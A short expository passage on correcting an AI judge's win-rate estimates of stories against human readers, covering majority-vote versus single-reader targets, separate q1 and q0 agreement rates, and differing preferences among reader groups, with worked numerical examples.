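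How the evaluator combines those readers' judgements also matters. Suppose 60% of readers prefer A's story in every pair. With one randomly chosen reader per pair, the target win rate is 60%, which is how often a typical reader would prefer A. With a majority vote of five readers per pair, the target becomes how often A's story would be the more popular one, which is 68% and approaches 100% with very large panels.

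Disagreement among readers can also reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose that 73% of readers prefer the more popular story in each pair, and that the judge always picks that story. If the judge gives A a win rate of 58%, A's win rate by majority opinion is also 58% and needs no correction. But a randomly chosen reader prefers A only 54% of the time, because 27% of readers prefer the less popular story in each pair.

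This judge always identifies the more popular story, but measured against individual readers, it has a q₁ of 0.79 and a q₀ of 0.66. Putting both values into the formula gives the right answer of 54%. An evaluator who knew only that the judge agreed with readers 73% of the time, and used 0.73 for both q₁ and q₀, would report 67%.

If groups of readers have different tastes, each group needs its own labels and corrected rate. In the earlier comparison of human and AI passages, experts preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs and lay readers in 44%. Labels drawn equally from both groups would correct a judge toward 63%, which matches neither group's preference. A hundred labels from two people can correct the judge toward those two people's taste but provide little evidence about anyone else's.
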